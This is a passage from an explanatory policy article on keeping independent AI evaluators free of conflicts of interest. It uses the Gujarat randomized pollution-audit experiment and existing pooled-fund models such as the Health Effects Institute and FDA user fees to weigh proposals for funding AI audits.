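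He also points to a tie that, unlike most, could bias an assessor against the company it assesses. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. American heart specialists use a stricter rule when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competitor's product may join the discussion but can't vote on the relevant recommendations.

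### The Gujarat audit experiment

The strongest evidence that payment changes what evaluators report comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state requires many polluting plants to have a private firm audit them every year. Under the usual system, each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of an alternative at 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator.

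The researchers randomly chose 233 of the plants for the new system, which ran for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the usual system reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors made them up to fit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited then cut pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations.

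Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully when the pool paid them. They had the same training, equipment and personal honesty in both cases, so the difference came from the system. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its audits.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the central pool from that of the repeat measurements. Smoke is also easier to check than the danger of an AI model. A technician can measure the same chimney again, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether Claude could automate AI research. A fund for AI evaluation could still pay a second group to repeat part of the work.

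### Pooled and public money for AI evaluation

Illinois will require annual independent audits of the largest frontier AI developers from 2028, the first such state requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Gujarat also required outside auditors, but their reports were mostly useless while the plants they audited chose and paid them. Barring auditors from owning shares in the developer would not fix that problem by itself. An independence rule would also need to specify who can choose the auditor and who can replace it after an unfavorable report.

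*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a system much closer to the successful half of the Gujarat experiment. AI companies would have to pay into a fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but could not choose the replacement. Evaluators would be paid for following an approved plan, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The fund would keep a reserve to pay for repeat evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat.

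Other proposals rely more on companies' goodwill. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to accredit auditors and assign them to companies, with optional industry fees. A company that expects a bad report could stay out. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, a group set up by the large AI companies, start a common fund. This could happen sooner than a law could pass, but the companies would help design their own supervision.

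Existing pooled funds have a mixed record:

- Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on it for more.
- American companies pay compulsory fees to a public board that supervises auditors. They still choose and pay the auditors themselves, so this model covers only part of what AI evaluation needs.
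- Drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's work on new medicines. Congress renews the fees every five years after the agency negotiates with the industry, which gives the companies some say over how it works.
- The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both carmakers and the US government, and committees independent of the sponsors review its projects. In 2000 it published a reanalysis that confirmed a disputed link between fine particles and early death, a result that its industry funders had little reason to want.

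The Health Effects Institute is the most encouraging example, because it reached an unwelcome conclusion on a question that mattered to its funders. AI companies could easily afford to fund a similar institute. A 0.2 per cent levy on Anthropic's revenue alone, which was running at $65 billion a year in August, would raise $130 million a year, close to the pace at which METR was collecting commitments.

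Public funding has its own problems. Governments buy AI, regulate it and quarrel with the companies that make it, as the Pentagon has with Anthropic. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left American agencies more open to political pressure. Public programmes may still involve the same private donors. The US National Science Foundation's $10.9 million programme on AI safety, for example, was a formal partnership with Open Philanthropy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

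A compulsory fund would pay for evaluating models, but it would be unlikely to pay Encode to lobby for a law, MIRI to campaign for a halt to AI development or the Future of Life Institute to give companies failing grades. Those groups would still need private donors. A donor with AI shares could most simply make the groups' work easier to trust by selling the shares and publishing the date of the sale.
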